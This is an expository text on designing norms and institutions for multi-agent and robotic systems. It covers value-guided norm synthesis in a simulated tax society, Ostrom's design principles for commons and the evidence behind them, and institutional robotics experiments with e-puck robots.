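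Once a designer can score a norm, a computer can search for the highest-scoring one. Montes and Sierra (2021) did this in *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems* for a toy society of 200 agents with random initial wealth between 0 and 100. In every round, agents pay a share of their wealth as tax into a common fund, which grows by 5 per cent and goes back to them. Ten agents always try to evade the tax.

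Four norms govern the society. They set the tax rate for each fifth of the population by wealth, the share of the fund that each fifth gets back, the probability of catching an evader (at most one half) and the size of the fine. A complete tax code therefore has twelve numbers. Montes and Sierra searched for good codes with a genetic algorithm, the method that Caldas and Coelho adapted to model the rise of conventions. They scored each code using 500 simulated runs of ten rounds each.

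The scores measured two values at the end of a run. *Equality* was 1 − 2*G*, where *G* is the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same wealth. *Fairness* was 2*P* − 1, where *P* is the proportion of evaders who end up in the poorest fifth. Two searches added in 2022 took both values into account. One maximised the product of the two scores, adjusted so that two negative scores could not give a positive product. The other maximised the lower of the two average scores.

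| What the search maximised | Equality | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | 0.95 | −0.28 |
| Fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| The product of the two | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| The lower of the two | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The code for equality nearly eliminated differences in wealth, with a Gini index of about 0.03, but only 36 per cent of evaders ended up in the poorest fifth. It taxed every group at between 20 and 35 per cent. The code for fairness took 1 per cent from the poorest fifth and about 70 per cent from each of the two richest fifths, and gave the largest share of the fund to the middle fifth. Evaders who escaped detection tended to become rich, so heavy taxes on the rich made them poorer. These taxes also made many honest agents poorer, so pursuing fairness increased equality somewhat, whereas pursuing equality reduced fairness.

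Policing mattered much more for fairness than for equality, even though both codes caught evaders about 45 per cent of the time and imposed similar fines. Montes and Sierra calculated each norm's *Shapley value*, a concept from game theory that here means the average improvement from adding the norm to the possible combinations of the others. For equality, tax collection contributed 0.50 and the other norms almost nothing. For fairness, detection contributed 0.46, redistribution 0.45 and fines 0.41.

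The model cannot show whether fines deter anybody, because its evaders never change their behaviour and the fines only move money. Montes and Sierra left out the agents' reasoning for simplicity, but they expect the best norms to depend on that reasoning.

### When the measure replaces the value

In ordinary speech, a tax code that ruins honest people is unfair, however poor it makes evaders. The formula for fairness takes no account of honest people. It also scores an evader in the second-poorest fifth of the society the same as an evader who is its richest member. Montes and Sierra noticed part of this problem when some evaders became much richer than the average honest agent under the code for equality. They say this "clearly goes against our sense" of a fair tax code, although their formula does not explicitly capture it.

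They reply that designers should inspect the results, using tools such as Shapley values, and revise the formulas until they are satisfied. This is reasonable, but it depends on somebody recognising an unfair result when the formula gives it a high score. That person is using an understanding of fairness that the formula doesn't capture, so the search cannot replace their judgement.

One alternative is to state directly how strongly each norm promotes each value, without evaluating outcomes. *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* discusses functions that do this. They need no simulation, but Montes and Sierra object that such approaches take the link between norm and value as given. In the hospital, somebody could declare that alternation strongly promotes fairness, and the method would not reveal that one patient waited 105 minutes. Even an imperfect measure of waiting times would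 give staff some evidence to debate.

Montes, Osman and colleagues (2023), in *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents*, want values to play a part in an agent's reasoning instead of serving as labels on actions or states. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) and *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) build on this literature by trying to learn what people value, so that a designer does not have to write the formula. Preference-based methods learn from people's choices between options, and inverse reinforcement learning looks for goals that would explain how somebody behaves. For example, hospital staff might compare the delivery records of two weeks and say which was fairer. They would probably reject the week with the 105-minute wait, and a program could learn from such answers that averages are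 not enough to judge fairness.

But people often behave in ways they would not defend. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that, besides representing the content of norms, a system must acquire them in a way that separates practices people treat as binding from mere trends, and that avoids principles too coarse to function as norms. If the robot usually goes to whichever ward complains loudest, a program that learns only from behaviour may infer that complaining entitles a ward to the robot. Asking staff for their judgements avoids some of this, as long as those asked include the people who lose out as well as those who complain.

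### Values without a common ranking

Even with a perfect record of what each person values, designers would still have to decide how to combine those values. Sierra and colleagues allow each agent its own preferences and suggest averaging them as one option. They concede that their approach eventually requires values to be *commensurable*, meaning measurable on a common scale, though it does not require any particular way of adding them up.

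The order in which scores are combined can reverse the verdict. Suppose two nurses score a new procedure for the robot. One gives it 0.8 for fairness and −0.2 for speed, and the other gives −0.2 for fairness and 0.8 for speed. If each nurse judges the procedure by its lower score, both get −0.2, and the average is also −0.2, which is a verdict against the procedure. If the hospital first averages the nurses' scores for each value, it gets 0.3 for both fairness and speed, so taking the lower score gives 0.3, a verdict in favour. Averaging at both stages gives the same result in either order, but it also lets a large gain in speed cancel a serious unfairness.

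The two combined searches in the tax model raise the same issue. One code scores 0.71 for equality and 0.88 for fairness, and the other scores 0.74 for both. Neither is better on both, and the two values don't determine how much fairness to give up for 0.03 of equality. In *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System*, Riad, de Carvalho and Golpayegani (2023) also search for norms that serve several values at once among agents who differ, using evolutionary algorithms with multiple objectives. Such algorithms can present a range of compromises without ranking them. This output seems more honest because it leaves the final choice to people who can defend it.

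Recent work treats combining values as a problem for the group. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the learning approach to whole societies with several objectives, and *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (2026) concerns agreement between value systems without a central authority. *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2025), a survey, arranges values in nested levels, from universal values to national, industry and organisational ones. Higher levels constrain lower ones, though the survey also describes value systems as elastic and dependent on context. These constraints can narrow a disagreement. For example, if the law forbids ranking patients by age, a hospital need not debate it, but the staff still have to choose between limiting the average wait and limiting the longest.

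Sometimes a better design removes much of the conflict between values. The Amsterdam Economic Board's *Value hierarchy* reports an example that van de Poel gave in a 2020 lecture. Dutch engineers first planned to dam the Oosterschelde, a sea inlet, to protect the land from floods. Fishermen and environmental groups objected that the dam would destroy the saltwater ecosystem. The engineers instead built a barrier that closes only in severe weather, which protected the land while keeping the water salty. Similarly, a small drug store near South ward might make sharing the robot much less contentious. However, somebody has to find such a design and pay for it, and the values that still conflict afterwards are no easier to rank.

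Any settlement will also become outdated. Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, say that a socio-technical system is in equilibrium when its norms and its members' values align, which is different from equilibrium in game theory. They expect any such alignment to be temporary, because people join and leave and their values change, so somebody has to keep refining the norms and influencing the members' values. Influencing values needs scrutiny, because a hospital could reach this equilibrium either by shortening South ward's waits or by persuading its nurses that long waits are fair.

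## Design principles drawn from human institutions

Some groups have kept refining their own norms for centuries. The groups Ostrom studied share a *common-pool resource*, such as a fishery, a forest or an irrigation canal, where it is hard to keep people out and whatever one person takes is unavailable to others. In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that the users of such a resource will ruin it unless somebody imposes a solution from outside. Many shared resources have collapsed, but others have lasted for generations under rules the users made themselves. Ostrom wanted to know what the ones that lasted had in common.

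### From rules to principles

In the 1980s, Ostrom and her colleagues at Indiana University gathered case studies by historians, anthropologists, engineers and others, and coded them in a database. She spent weeks looking for specific rules that were associated with survival, rereading the cases and redoing the statistics, and thought herself "a dope" because she found none, as she recalled in a chapter of *Property Rights and Land Policies* (Ingram and Hong, 2009).

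She then looked for more general features that the rules shared. One village may pay a guard to watch its canal, another may rotate the job, and a third may arrange turns so that neighbours see one another irrigate. The rules differ, but each provides monitoring. She also checked the failures, because a feature that is just as common among them cannot explain survival. From this work she drew the eight *design principles* in *Governing the Commons*. She did not think the farmers and fishers had these principles in mind.

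| Principle | What it asks for | What tends to go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Boundaries | It is clear who may use the resource and where it begins and ends | Strangers take what members have left for later |
| 2. Fit and proportionality | Rules suit local conditions, and people who put more in get more out | Those who bear the costs find the rules unfair and stop following them |
| 3. Collective choice | Most people affected by the rules can help to change them | Distant officials miss local changes, or a local elite writes rules for itself |
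| 4. Monitoring | Monitors are users or answer to users | People suspect that others are cheating and stop holding back |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | Penalties start small and rise with serious or repeated breaches | Small breaches spread, or a harsh penalty for a mistake turns a member against the group |
| 6. Conflict resolution | Users can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and locally | People interpret a rule differently, and their quarrels destroy trust |
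| 7. Right to organise | Outside authorities accept that users may make rules | A member who loses a vote gets an official to overturn it |
| 8. Nesting | Larger bodies deal with what passes between smaller groups | Well-run groups harm one another |

The fifth principle puzzled Ostrom, because the first fine in many lasting commons was far smaller than what a farmer could gain by breaking the rule. She thought many people will follow a rule, even when breaking it would benefit them, as long as they believe most others follow it. When such a person gets a small fine, she learns that somebody noticed her offence and would probably notice other people's too, and that the group still trusts her.

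### Rules for changing rules

Ostrom did not count an institution as robust just because it was old. Its users also had to be able to change its everyday rules by following higher ones. Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis (2012), in *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions*, summarise the three levels of rules she distinguished:

- *Operational* rules govern daily use, including who may take how much, who keeps watch and what happens to offenders.
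- *Collective-choice* rules govern how the group makes and changes operational rules.
- *Constitutional* rules determine who may make the collective-choice rules, and how.

For the two wards that share a delivery robot, taking turns is an operational rule. A requirement that both ward managers agree to any change in that rule would be a collective-choice rule. The hospital board's decision to give this power to managers, and not to nurses or patients, would be a constitutional rule.

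Lower-level rules are usually easier to change, and people change them while the higher-level rules stay fixed, so everyone still knows roughly what to expect. But fixed higher-level rules can leave a group unable to change an arrangement that works against it. In Caldas and Coelho's simulation, small players had no vote on the rule that gave large players more votes.

### Sharing a ditch in New Mexico

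Migrants from Spain brought shared irrigation to New Mexico, where farmers still run ditches called *acequias* together. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, draw on Cox's research in the Taos Valley. In a good year, each member's share of the water and of the maintenance work is proportional to the land he owns. In a drought, the rule for sharing water changes so that every member gets enough to survive.

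For example, suppose three families own 2, 4 and 14 acres, and each needs at least 2 hours of water a week to save its vegetables. Suppose also that their drought rule first gives every family 2 hours, then shares the rest in proportion to the land each owns.

| Land | Good week, 40 hours by land | Drought, 10 hours by land | Drought, 2 hours each and the rest by land |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 acres | 4 | 1 | 2.4 |
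| 4 acres | 8 | 2 | 2.8 |
| 14 acres | 28 | 7 | 4.8 |

Dividing ten hours of water in proportion to land would ruin the smallest family and leave it little reason to join the spring ditch work. Proportionality conflicts here with fit to local conditions, and the acequias prioritise fit while the drought lasts.

Acequia farmers can monitor each other with little effort. They irrigate one section at a time, so they do it in public and their neighbours can see who takes too much. Disputes between acequias have gone to outside courts under successive national governments, and some agreements that territorial courts reached more than a century ago are still the basis for sharing water. These courts fit Ostrom's sixth principle only loosely, since it is about access to a cheap *local* forum, but a dispute between two acequias needs a judge who belongs to neither.

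### Counting successes and failures

Cox and his co-authors, all at Ostrom's own university, reviewed 91 studies published after her book and rated each from 1 (highly unsupportive of the principles) to 5 (highly supportive). The average was 3.73. The nine mostly theoretical studies averaged 2.33, which means that much of the criticism was not based on field evidence.

They also coded 77 cases as successes or failures where the original author was clear enough, and split three of the principles into two parts each. The table shows how often each feature was present among the cases with the necessary information.

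| Feature | Present in successes | Present in failures |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around users | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 |
| Clear boundaries around the resource | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 |
| Rules that fit local conditions | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 |
| Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Collective choice | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 |
| Monitors present | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 |
| Monitors who are users or answer to them | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 |
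| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 |
| Conflict resolution | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 |
| Right to organise | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 |
| Nesting | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 |

Every feature was more common among successes. The difference was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level for all except nesting, which was significant only at the 10 per cent level. Having monitors who answered to the users was more strongly associated with success than simply having monitors.

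The 31 studies that never mentioned Ostrom's principles supported them slightly more, on average, than the 60 that set out to test them. This is some evidence against the concern that researchers who admire Ostrom might notice her principles more readily in a thriving fishery than in a ruined one. The gaps in the data are a bigger worry. Only 22 of the 77 cases could be used to test proportionality, and researchers may be more likely to describe a feature when it seemed to matter.

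Counting features one at a time also cannot show whether they work together. Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, recoded 69 of the same cases, covering forests, fisheries and irrigation. Under their stricter test, a case succeeded only if the resource had not deteriorated and its users had no serious problems of conflict or trust. Of the 69 cases, 39 succeeded and 30 failed. The successful cases had an average of 8.7 of the eleven features, compared with 4.3 for the failures. Every case with ten or eleven features succeeded.

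To find which combinations mattered, Baggio and colleagues used *qualitative comparative analysis*. This method treats each case as a list of yes-or-no conditions and uses logic to find the smallest sets of conditions associated with an outcome. It needs complete information, which was available for only 27 cases. In these, two combinations were associated with success in irrigation and forestry, one lacking only nesting and the other lacking only collective choice. Successful fisheries had all eleven features.

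Eleven yes-or-no features allow 2,048 combinations, so 27 cases cover very few of them. Baggio and colleagues repeated the analysis twice on all 69 cases, treating features with missing data first as absent and then as present. The combinations linked to success were not stable enough for them to recommend any for general use. A looser pattern was more stable. Rules that fit local conditions and benefits in proportion to contributions were common in successes of all three kinds and seldom occurred together in failures.

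They also suggest that the resource affects which principles matter most. A farmer at the end of a canal can look upstream to see why he has no water, so monitoring is practical there. Tuna boats are much harder to watch, so controlling who may fish matters more. This is plausible, but the fishery evidence is thin, because 13 of the 20 cases have no information on whether monitors were accountable.

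Another problem is that their measure of success overlaps with two of the principles. Its fuller version, in a companion paper, takes account of collective choice and equity among users as well as the state of the resource. Part of the association between the principles and success may therefore come from how success is defined.

### What the counts show about cause

The Ostrom Workshop at Indiana University calls the principles "best practices" in *Ostrom Design Principles*. This suggests that a group that adopts them will do better, which none of these counts can establish. Cox and colleagues cite two statistical studies of Indian forests. In one, forests were in better condition where villages had hired guards for more months. In the other, which covered 95 forests, those with guards were in worse condition, and the researchers concluded that villagers hire guards when their forest is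 in trouble. Someone who mistook that correlation for cause and effect would dismiss the guards and probably make the forest worse.

Success can also lead groups to adopt the principles, since a prosperous fishery can afford monitors. A third factor may also produce both. Singleton and Taylor argue that Ostrom's successful groups were communities whose members were vulnerable to one another. This mutual vulnerability might lead people to look after a resource and also make it easier for them to agree on rules. A designer who gave the same rules to a group of strangers might then not get the same results.

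Two forests in the hills of Nepal both had paid guards. Local households paid and supervised the guards in one forest, while local authorities paid them in the other, where people had begun to take too much wood. Because both forests had guards, comparing them gives somewhat better evidence about accountability than the overall counts do, though the two forests may also differ in many other ways.

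Experiments can isolate a cause more convincingly. Ostrom reports that people in the laboratory overused a shared resource when they decided anonymously and could not communicate, but not when they could talk face to face. This result supports Caldas and Coelho's conjecture that discussion helps groups, but the experiment tests only discussion, not the eight principles.

### Adding the principles one at a time

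A researcher can add a principle to a simulation and see what changes. Pitt and colleagues were interested in systems such as power grids and cloud computing, where programs with different owners share limited resources and nobody controls all the programs. They wrote the first six principles in the *Event Calculus*, a logic for working out which facts hold after a series of events. One rule gives an agent the power to request resources if it is a member, has not yet made a request in the current round and is not under sanction. A request from an outsider has no effect, just as a couple is not married if a passer-by recites the words of the ceremony. The outsider can still physically take resources, so the system also needs monitoring.

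For the experiments, Pitt and colleagues rewrote this logic as an ordinary program instead of running it directly. In the program, 100 members and 20 outsiders draw on a pool that holds up to 10,000 units. Members request about 50 units each in nine rounds out of ten, so total demand averages 4,500 units a round. The pool refills after every round, sometimes by less than members want. A run ends when the pool is empty, no members remain, or 500 rounds have passed.

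The principles work as follows:

1. A monitor checks some of the outsiders and removes any it catches taking resources.
2. An agent called the head allocates resources, either by meeting requests in order until the pool runs out or by rationing everyone.
3. Members vote in every round on which of these methods to use. Without this principle, an outside authority chooses every 50 rounds.
4. A monitor checks some of the members, and those it catches taking too much are expelled.
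5. Offenders are suspended for 5, 10 and then 15 rounds before they risk expulsion.
6. A suspended member can appeal, and wins if it has a clean record for the previous 30 rounds.

Pitt and colleagues ran each combination 100 times. In the first set of runs below, all members obeyed the rules. In the second, half were prepared to take up to 20 per cent more than their share, and some members also took the wrong amount by accident. In both sets, half the outsiders stole. The last column gives the total amount the agents took, as a share of the theoretical maximum.

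| Members | Principles | What happened | Total taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| All obey | 1 | Every pool was empty by about round 140 | 30% |
| All obey | 1–2 | A fifth of the pools lasted more than twice as long | 39% |
| All obey | 1–3 | Every pool lasted 500 rounds | 99.5% |
| Half cheat, some slip | 1–3 | Four-fifths of the pools were empty before round 140, and the rest soon after round 300 | 38% |
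| Half cheat, some slip | 1–4 | Few pools emptied, but far more than 50 members were expelled | 50% |
| Half cheat, some slip | 1–5 | No pool emptied, and many more members stayed | 77% |
| Half cheat, some slip | 1–6 | Very few pools emptied, and membership was higher still | 79% |

Applying the fourth principle alone expelled honest members as well as cheats. In each round, 5 per cent of members made a mistake and the monitor checked 10 per cent. If half of the mistakes meant taking too much, an honest member had a 0.25 per cent chance of expulsion per round, or about 71 per cent over 500 rounds. Suspending offenders before expelling them gave honest members time to recover and cheats a chance to reform.

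Monitoring could also do more harm than good. Each check on a member took 50 units from the pool, so checking ten members a round took 500 units, about a ninth of normal demand. When all the members were honest, this emptied every pool before round 150. When half the members cheated and nobody made mistakes, checking ten members a round saved 70 per cent of the pools, while checking one saved none.

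Pitt and colleagues conclude that the principles are necessary and sufficient for lasting electronic institutions. Their results contradict the claim that all the principles are necessary, since honest members needed only three of them and frequent monitoring ruined those members. The principles are sufficient at most in the settings they tried, where cheats reformed after a suspension because the program allowed it, and the monitor never made a mistake.

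The benefit of voting is also unclear, because the outside authority chose between queueing and rationing in the same way as the members, but only every 50 rounds. The experiment therefore shows that updating the rule quickly helps. An outside authority that decided in every round might have done as well as the members.

In 2014 Pitt, Dídac Busquets and Sam Macbeth extended this line of work in *Distributive Justice for Self-Organised Common-Pool Resource Management*, where agents vote on how much weight to give competing claims to a resource. Other researchers have since run similar games with language-model agents, which are not scripted to reform after a penalty.

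### Larger groups and blurred boundaries

The simulation had one pool and no government, so it left out the eighth principle and met the seventh by default. Critics such as the ecologist Fikret Berkes and the political scientist Oran Young doubt that principles from small communities apply to larger-scale problems. Real commons also have neighbours and markets, and trade can weaken even a small one from outside. On coral reefs in Papua New Guinea, for instance, communities close to markets had probably overfished the more valuable species.

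Other critics object to the emphasis on boundaries. Herders in dry parts of Africa move with the rain and negotiate access to one another's land, which a fence would prevent. Ostrom replied that boundaries can be clear without being rigid. Herders often have a home territory, a wider range for normal seasons and a further area for droughts, and know who has priority in each. Boundaries that officials draw can be worse than fuzzy ones. Maps of Guatemala's Maya Biosphere Reserve show clear borders, but in one farming community in its buffer zone, almost 80 per cent of the farmers surveyed knew nothing about the reserve.

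Nesting is the main reply to the objection about scale. Farmers on one branch of a canal can make their own rules, while representatives of all the branches decide how much water each branch gets. Neither group needs to know everything about the other. Cox and colleagues also count links between neighbouring groups as nesting, even if no higher body joins them.

With this reply, part of the problem recurs at a higher level. If ten villages share a river, each gains by letting its own farmers take too much, so the villages need boundaries, monitors and sanctions for one another. They may also know and trust one another less than farmers on a single ditch. Nesting had the weakest support in the 2010 count, which covered only community-based systems. Cox and colleagues say they cannot answer the objection empirically, though they think several of the principles could plausibly apply to larger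 systems.

### Lasting and deserving to last

Ostrom's principles describe institutions that endured. The political philosopher Robert Goodin asked instead what makes an institution well designed, in *The Theory of Institutional Design* (1996). His criteria come from argument, so no count of fisheries could refute them. Goodin recommends:

- *revisability*, because designers make mistakes and circumstances change;
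- *robustness*, so that an institution can withstand shocks and changes only for good reason;
- *sensitivity to motivational complexity*, which means allowing for people who act on principle as well as those who act from self-interest;
- *publicity*, so that those in charge could defend what the institution does in public;
- *variability*, so that different places can try different arrangements and learn from one another.

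The two lists partly agree: collective choice makes rules revisable, and a small first fine suits people who mean well. But publicity has no counterpart among Ostrom's eight principles. Suppose the fishing families of a harbour divide the catch fairly among themselves, watch one another, punish offenders lightly and exclude everyone whose grandparents were not born there. They could satisfy all eight principles and keep the fish stock healthy for a century, but they might still find it hard to justify the exclusion to a neighbour who has lived beside the harbour all her life and is not allowed to fish there.

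## Institutions used to coordinate robots

Robots need rules in a form they can execute, whereas the farmers and fishers Ostrom studied could explain their rules to a newcomer, who would fill in the gaps with common sense. Silva and Lima's institutional robotics is one way to provide executable rules.

### A network of institutions as the control system

Many engineers coordinate groups of robots through *swarm robotics*, in which each robot follows a few simple rules and reacts only to what is near it. Order emerges from many such reactions, and no robot has a role that the others recognise.

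In institutional robotics, a network of institutions controls the group. Some robots take on roles, and the others recognise those roles and act accordingly. Any robot can in principle fill any role, so if the group loses a robot that was directing traffic, for example, another can replace it.

In 2015, Silva and colleagues argued that using institutions to coordinate robots suits places where many people and robots interact over a long time. A large hospital might have dozens of robots and thousands of staff, patients and visitors. Most of them will never know one another, so they have to rely on shared rules and roles, as strangers do on the road.

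Some evidence from economics suggests that good rules can make up for simple participants. Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder simulated a double auction, a market in which both buyers and sellers announce prices. Their "zero-intelligence" traders made random offers under rules that forbade them to trade at a loss, and the market still allocated goods efficiently. This is encouraging for designers of cheap robots with little computing power. However, the result depends on that market's rules. Caldas and Coelho's players were also simple, but they settled on an inferior colour half the time.

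### From rules to a running program

Pereira (2013), in *Advancing Social Interactions Among Robots*, turned the idea into a program that a robot can run. He used *Petri nets*, diagrams in which tokens move between *places* through *transitions*. A transition can fire when every place leading into it holds a token. When it fires, it removes those tokens and puts one in each place it leads to. In Pereira's version, each place represents an action, such as moving forward, and each transition represents a condition, such as detecting an obstacle. The robot performs the action of any place that holds a token, and the token moves on when the next transition's condition is met.

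A designer builds the controller in four steps:

1. Write a net for the robot's *individual behaviour*, which is what it would do if it were alone.
2. Write a separate net for each institution, which covers dealings with other robots or with people.
3. Give each institution a start condition, an end condition and a rule about what else may run at the same time. The rule may allow everything, stop the individual behaviour, stop all other institutions, or stop both.
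4. Run a program that joins the nets. It adds places that show whether each part is active or idle, and transitions that apply the rules from step 3.

Every robot has a copy of the result and runs it using its own sensors. The table lists the parts for a task in which robots carry items through a narrow corridor.

| Part | Starts when | Ends when | What it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry items (individual behaviour) | The experiment begins | – | Nothing |
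| Obey a traffic regulator | The robot receives a stop message | It receives a go message | Carrying |
| Act as a traffic regulator | The robot meets another in the corridor | The period of regulation is over | Everything else |

Suppose a robot is carrying an item when it receives a stop message. The token that marks "carry" as active moves to an idle place, and "obey" becomes active. When the go message arrives, the tokens move back and the robot resumes where it left off. The designer can later change how robots should obey without changing the instructions for carrying.

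Pereira proved that joining the nets preserves two properties: no place ever holds more than one token, and no transition becomes permanently unable to fire. This rules out some program faults, but it cannot prevent two robots from physically blocking each other.

The rules in step 3 are crude because an institution's definition cannot refer to the particular institutions it conflicts with. In one of Pereira's examples, robots map an area where people are working. One institution makes a robot slow down near people, and can run alongside mapping. Another moves the robots quickly out of the way when there is an alarm, and stops every other institution. Taken literally, this means that the robots would no longer slow down near people during an evacuation, so the designer would have to repeat that precaution in the emergency institution. Pereira accepts such restrictive rules because they keep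 the parts separate.

The designer also partly decides what counts as an institution. Driving on the right could be part of a robot's individual behaviour if the robot will never leave France, but a robot that may cross to Britain needs it as a separate rule with its own start and end conditions.

### Forty robots that keep in touch

Pereira first tested the controller on a task that other researchers had programmed, in which robots roam while staying in wireless contact. Each robot's individual behaviour was to drive forward and avoid obstacles. One institution made a robot turn round if it lost contact with a neighbour and had too few neighbours left. The other made it turn in a random direction once it had regained contact.

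In simulations with 40 robots, repeated 100 times for each controller, the institutional controller closely reproduced the earlier controller's results. Pereira then ran it on real e-pucks, small wheeled robots about 7 centimetres across, in an arena 3 metres square. He made ten half-hour runs with 20 robots and five with 40. The groups stayed together, and the robots' average distance from the centre of the group was less than the 0.7-metre range of their radios. With 40 robots, the group drifted across the arena about twice as fast as in simulation. Pereira suggests this was because the robots' translucent bodies made them harder to detect, so they sometimes collided.

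The experiment shows that the controller works on cheap hardware, but not that institutions improve coordination, because the earlier controller had achieved the same result without them. The rule "turn round when you lose contact" can also hardly be called an institution, because the task has no roles and no robot has to recognise what another is entitled to do. Pereira chose the task as a simple check before moving on to harder cases.

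### Traffic regulators in a corridor

The corridor task has roles. Simulated e-pucks picked up virtual items in one room and delivered them to another, through a corridor too narrow for two robots to pass. When two robots met head-on, each checked whether a regulator was already serving the room it had come from. If there was none, the robot took on that role and backed out to stand at the entrance. If other robots had followed it into the corridor and were blocking its way, the role passed to the last one to enter, which could back out more easily.

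The two regulators then took turns letting robots through. A robot that was told to stop repeated the message to those behind it, so a queue formed. After a set number of direction changes, both regulators gave up the role and went back to carrying items.

Pereira compared this with a swarm that had no regulators. When two of its robots met in the corridor, each waited for a time proportional to how long it had already been inside, then turned back if the other had not, so the robot that had come further tended to get through. He tested groups of 7, 15 and 20 robots in corridors of 50, 100 and 200 centimetres, with 30 runs of 15 minutes for each method in each of the nine combinations.

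Regulators do not deliver items themselves, so they must help the other robots deliver enough extra to compensate. If two of seven robots regulate, each of the other five must deliver 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 times as much as before for the group's total to stay the same. The table lists this figure and the actual result for each group size.

| Robots | Extra deliveries each carrier needs to make | Result |
|---|---|---|
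| 7 | 40% | The swarm delivered more in every corridor |
| 15 | 15% | About equal in the shortest corridor; the group with regulators delivered more in the other two |
| 20 | 11% | Much the same as with 15 |

The regulators reduced the number of encounters in the corridor in all nine settings, and results varied less from run to run. With seven robots, though, there were few encounters to prevent, because the robots in such a small swarm tended to form a line on their own after the first few and move through the corridor together.

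The comparison favours the regulators. Pereira adjusted their timing to suit each corridor and group size but did not try to optimise the swarm, and he notes that some local communication might have improved it. A central program also signalled to robots when to take on the role and kept the two regulators in step. The swarm had neither roles nor a central source of information, so the experiment cannot show how much the roles alone contributed. Pereira thinks the robots could do the central program's job themselves, but he did not test this.

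He ran these simulations before developing the Petri-net controller, which later produced similar results. He could not repeat the simulated experiments on real robots because the e-puck's camera interfered with its short-range messages.

In a further study, the robots adjusted part of the timing themselves. Each robot estimated the crossing time from its own crossings and, while queuing, averaged its estimate with its neighbours'. A robot that had met another in the corridor reset its estimate to a cautious maximum, which then spread along the queue. When Pereira suddenly changed the length of the corridor, a seven-robot group's estimates moved towards the new crossing time. In Ostrom's terms, the robots changed a number in an operational rule, using a procedure that the designers had fixed.

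### An assembler that takes a fee

All the robots in the corridor benefited from smoother traffic, but in Pereira's third experiment the robots had conflicting interests. Fifty simulated robots carried components of four types to an assembly site with ten numbered slots. A finished piece consisted of one component of each type, placed in the right order in four neighbouring slots.

The robots used energy continuously and stopped working if they ran out. A robot that filled a slot received as many units of energy as the slot's number, so slot 10 gave ten times as much as slot 1. When a piece was finished, its contributors shared another 200 units, 50 for each component.

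Without an institution, each robot chose where to put its component. It valued a slot at the slot's number, plus a fraction of the 50 units if the component could help complete a piece there. The fraction was 0.9 for *far-sighted* robots and 0.1 for *short-sighted* ones. Pereira took this distinction from Ostrom's contrast between local fishers, who hope their grandchildren will fish the same waters, and mobile crews, who can move on when the fish run out.

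For example, suppose a component would help complete a piece in slot 3 but not in slot 10. A far-sighted robot values slot 3 at 3 + 0.9 × 50 = 48, so it puts the component there. A short-sighted robot values slot 3 at 3 + 0.1 × 50 = 8, so it chooses slot 10, which gives it 10 units.

In 100 runs of each mixture, the robots kept working as long as fewer than about 60 per cent of them were short-sighted. Beyond that point, more and more of them ran out of energy. Even groups with no short-sighted robots finished far fewer pieces than would have been possible, because components arrived in an unhelpful order.

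Pereira then gave one robot the role of assembler. The others handed over their components, and the assembler chose the slots and kept a share of the 200 units as a fee. The number of short-sighted robots no longer mattered. The group kept working with fees of up to about 80 per cent but failed at 90 per cent.

A rough calculation shows why. A round trip to fetch a component used at least about 10 units of energy. The assembler used slots 1 to 8, so if it filled them equally often, the carrier received an average of 4.5 units for delivering a component. With a fee of 80 per cent, the carrier later received another 10 units, for a total of 14.5. With a fee of 90 per cent, it later received only 5 more, for a total of 9.5, which was less than the trip used.

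The assembler solved the conflict by regimentation, which left short-sighted robots as selfish as before but took away their choice. They also could not object to the fee, hold back components or leave. Ostrom's principle of proportionality suggests that people who had to give up 80 per cent of a reward would do some of these things. The model can therefore show when a group would run out of energy, but not the earlier point at which people would stop cooperating.

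The assembler also made the group less adaptable. Pereira found that moving some component supplies closer to the site improved results when robots chose their own slots. With an assembler, moving supplies either closer or further away made results worse. Robots brought too many components of some types, and the assembler kept them queuing when they could have been fetching something else. Pereira notes that a better-designed assembler might avoid this. The result still illustrates what Ostrom meant by fit to local conditions, because a rule that suited one layout kept the robots from benefiting from another.

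In all these experiments, the designers chose the institutions, the robots accepted them, and no humans took part. Pereira named experiments among people as the next main objective, and his colleagues planned to send robots to the children's ward of a cancer hospital as part of the European project MOnarCH.

### The same game with different players

A robot developed in MOnarCH later played a game with a child in Sweden, as Stevan Tomic, Federico Pecora and Alessandro Saffiotti describe in *Norms, Institutions, and Robots*. Pereira's institutions are programs, written as Petri nets, which people cannot execute. The paper addresses the need for rules that apply to both people and robots. For example, "the goalkeeper must defend the goal" should mean the same thing whether a child or a robot is in goal.

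Tomic and his co-authors therefore describe an institution without mentioning any particular player or place. It has four components, which they illustrate with football:

- *artefacts*, such as a ball, a field and two goals;
- *roles*, such as goalkeeper and referee;
- *actions*, such as attacking and defending;
- *norms*, which connect the other three, such as "a goalkeeper must defend her own goal", and which also limit how many agents may fill each role.

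A separate description of the physical setting lists the agents and objects in it, the agents' behaviours, and what each agent can do with each object. A *grounding* then maps the institution onto the setting. For instance, children in a meadow might decide that two trees are a goal and that Tom is the goalkeeper.

| In the institution | Among children in a meadow | Among robots in a competition |
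|---|---|---|
| Goalkeeper | Tom | A humanoid robot |
| Goal | Two trees | A goal frame |
| Field | The meadow | A marked floor |
| Defending | Blocking the ball | A programmed blocking behaviour |

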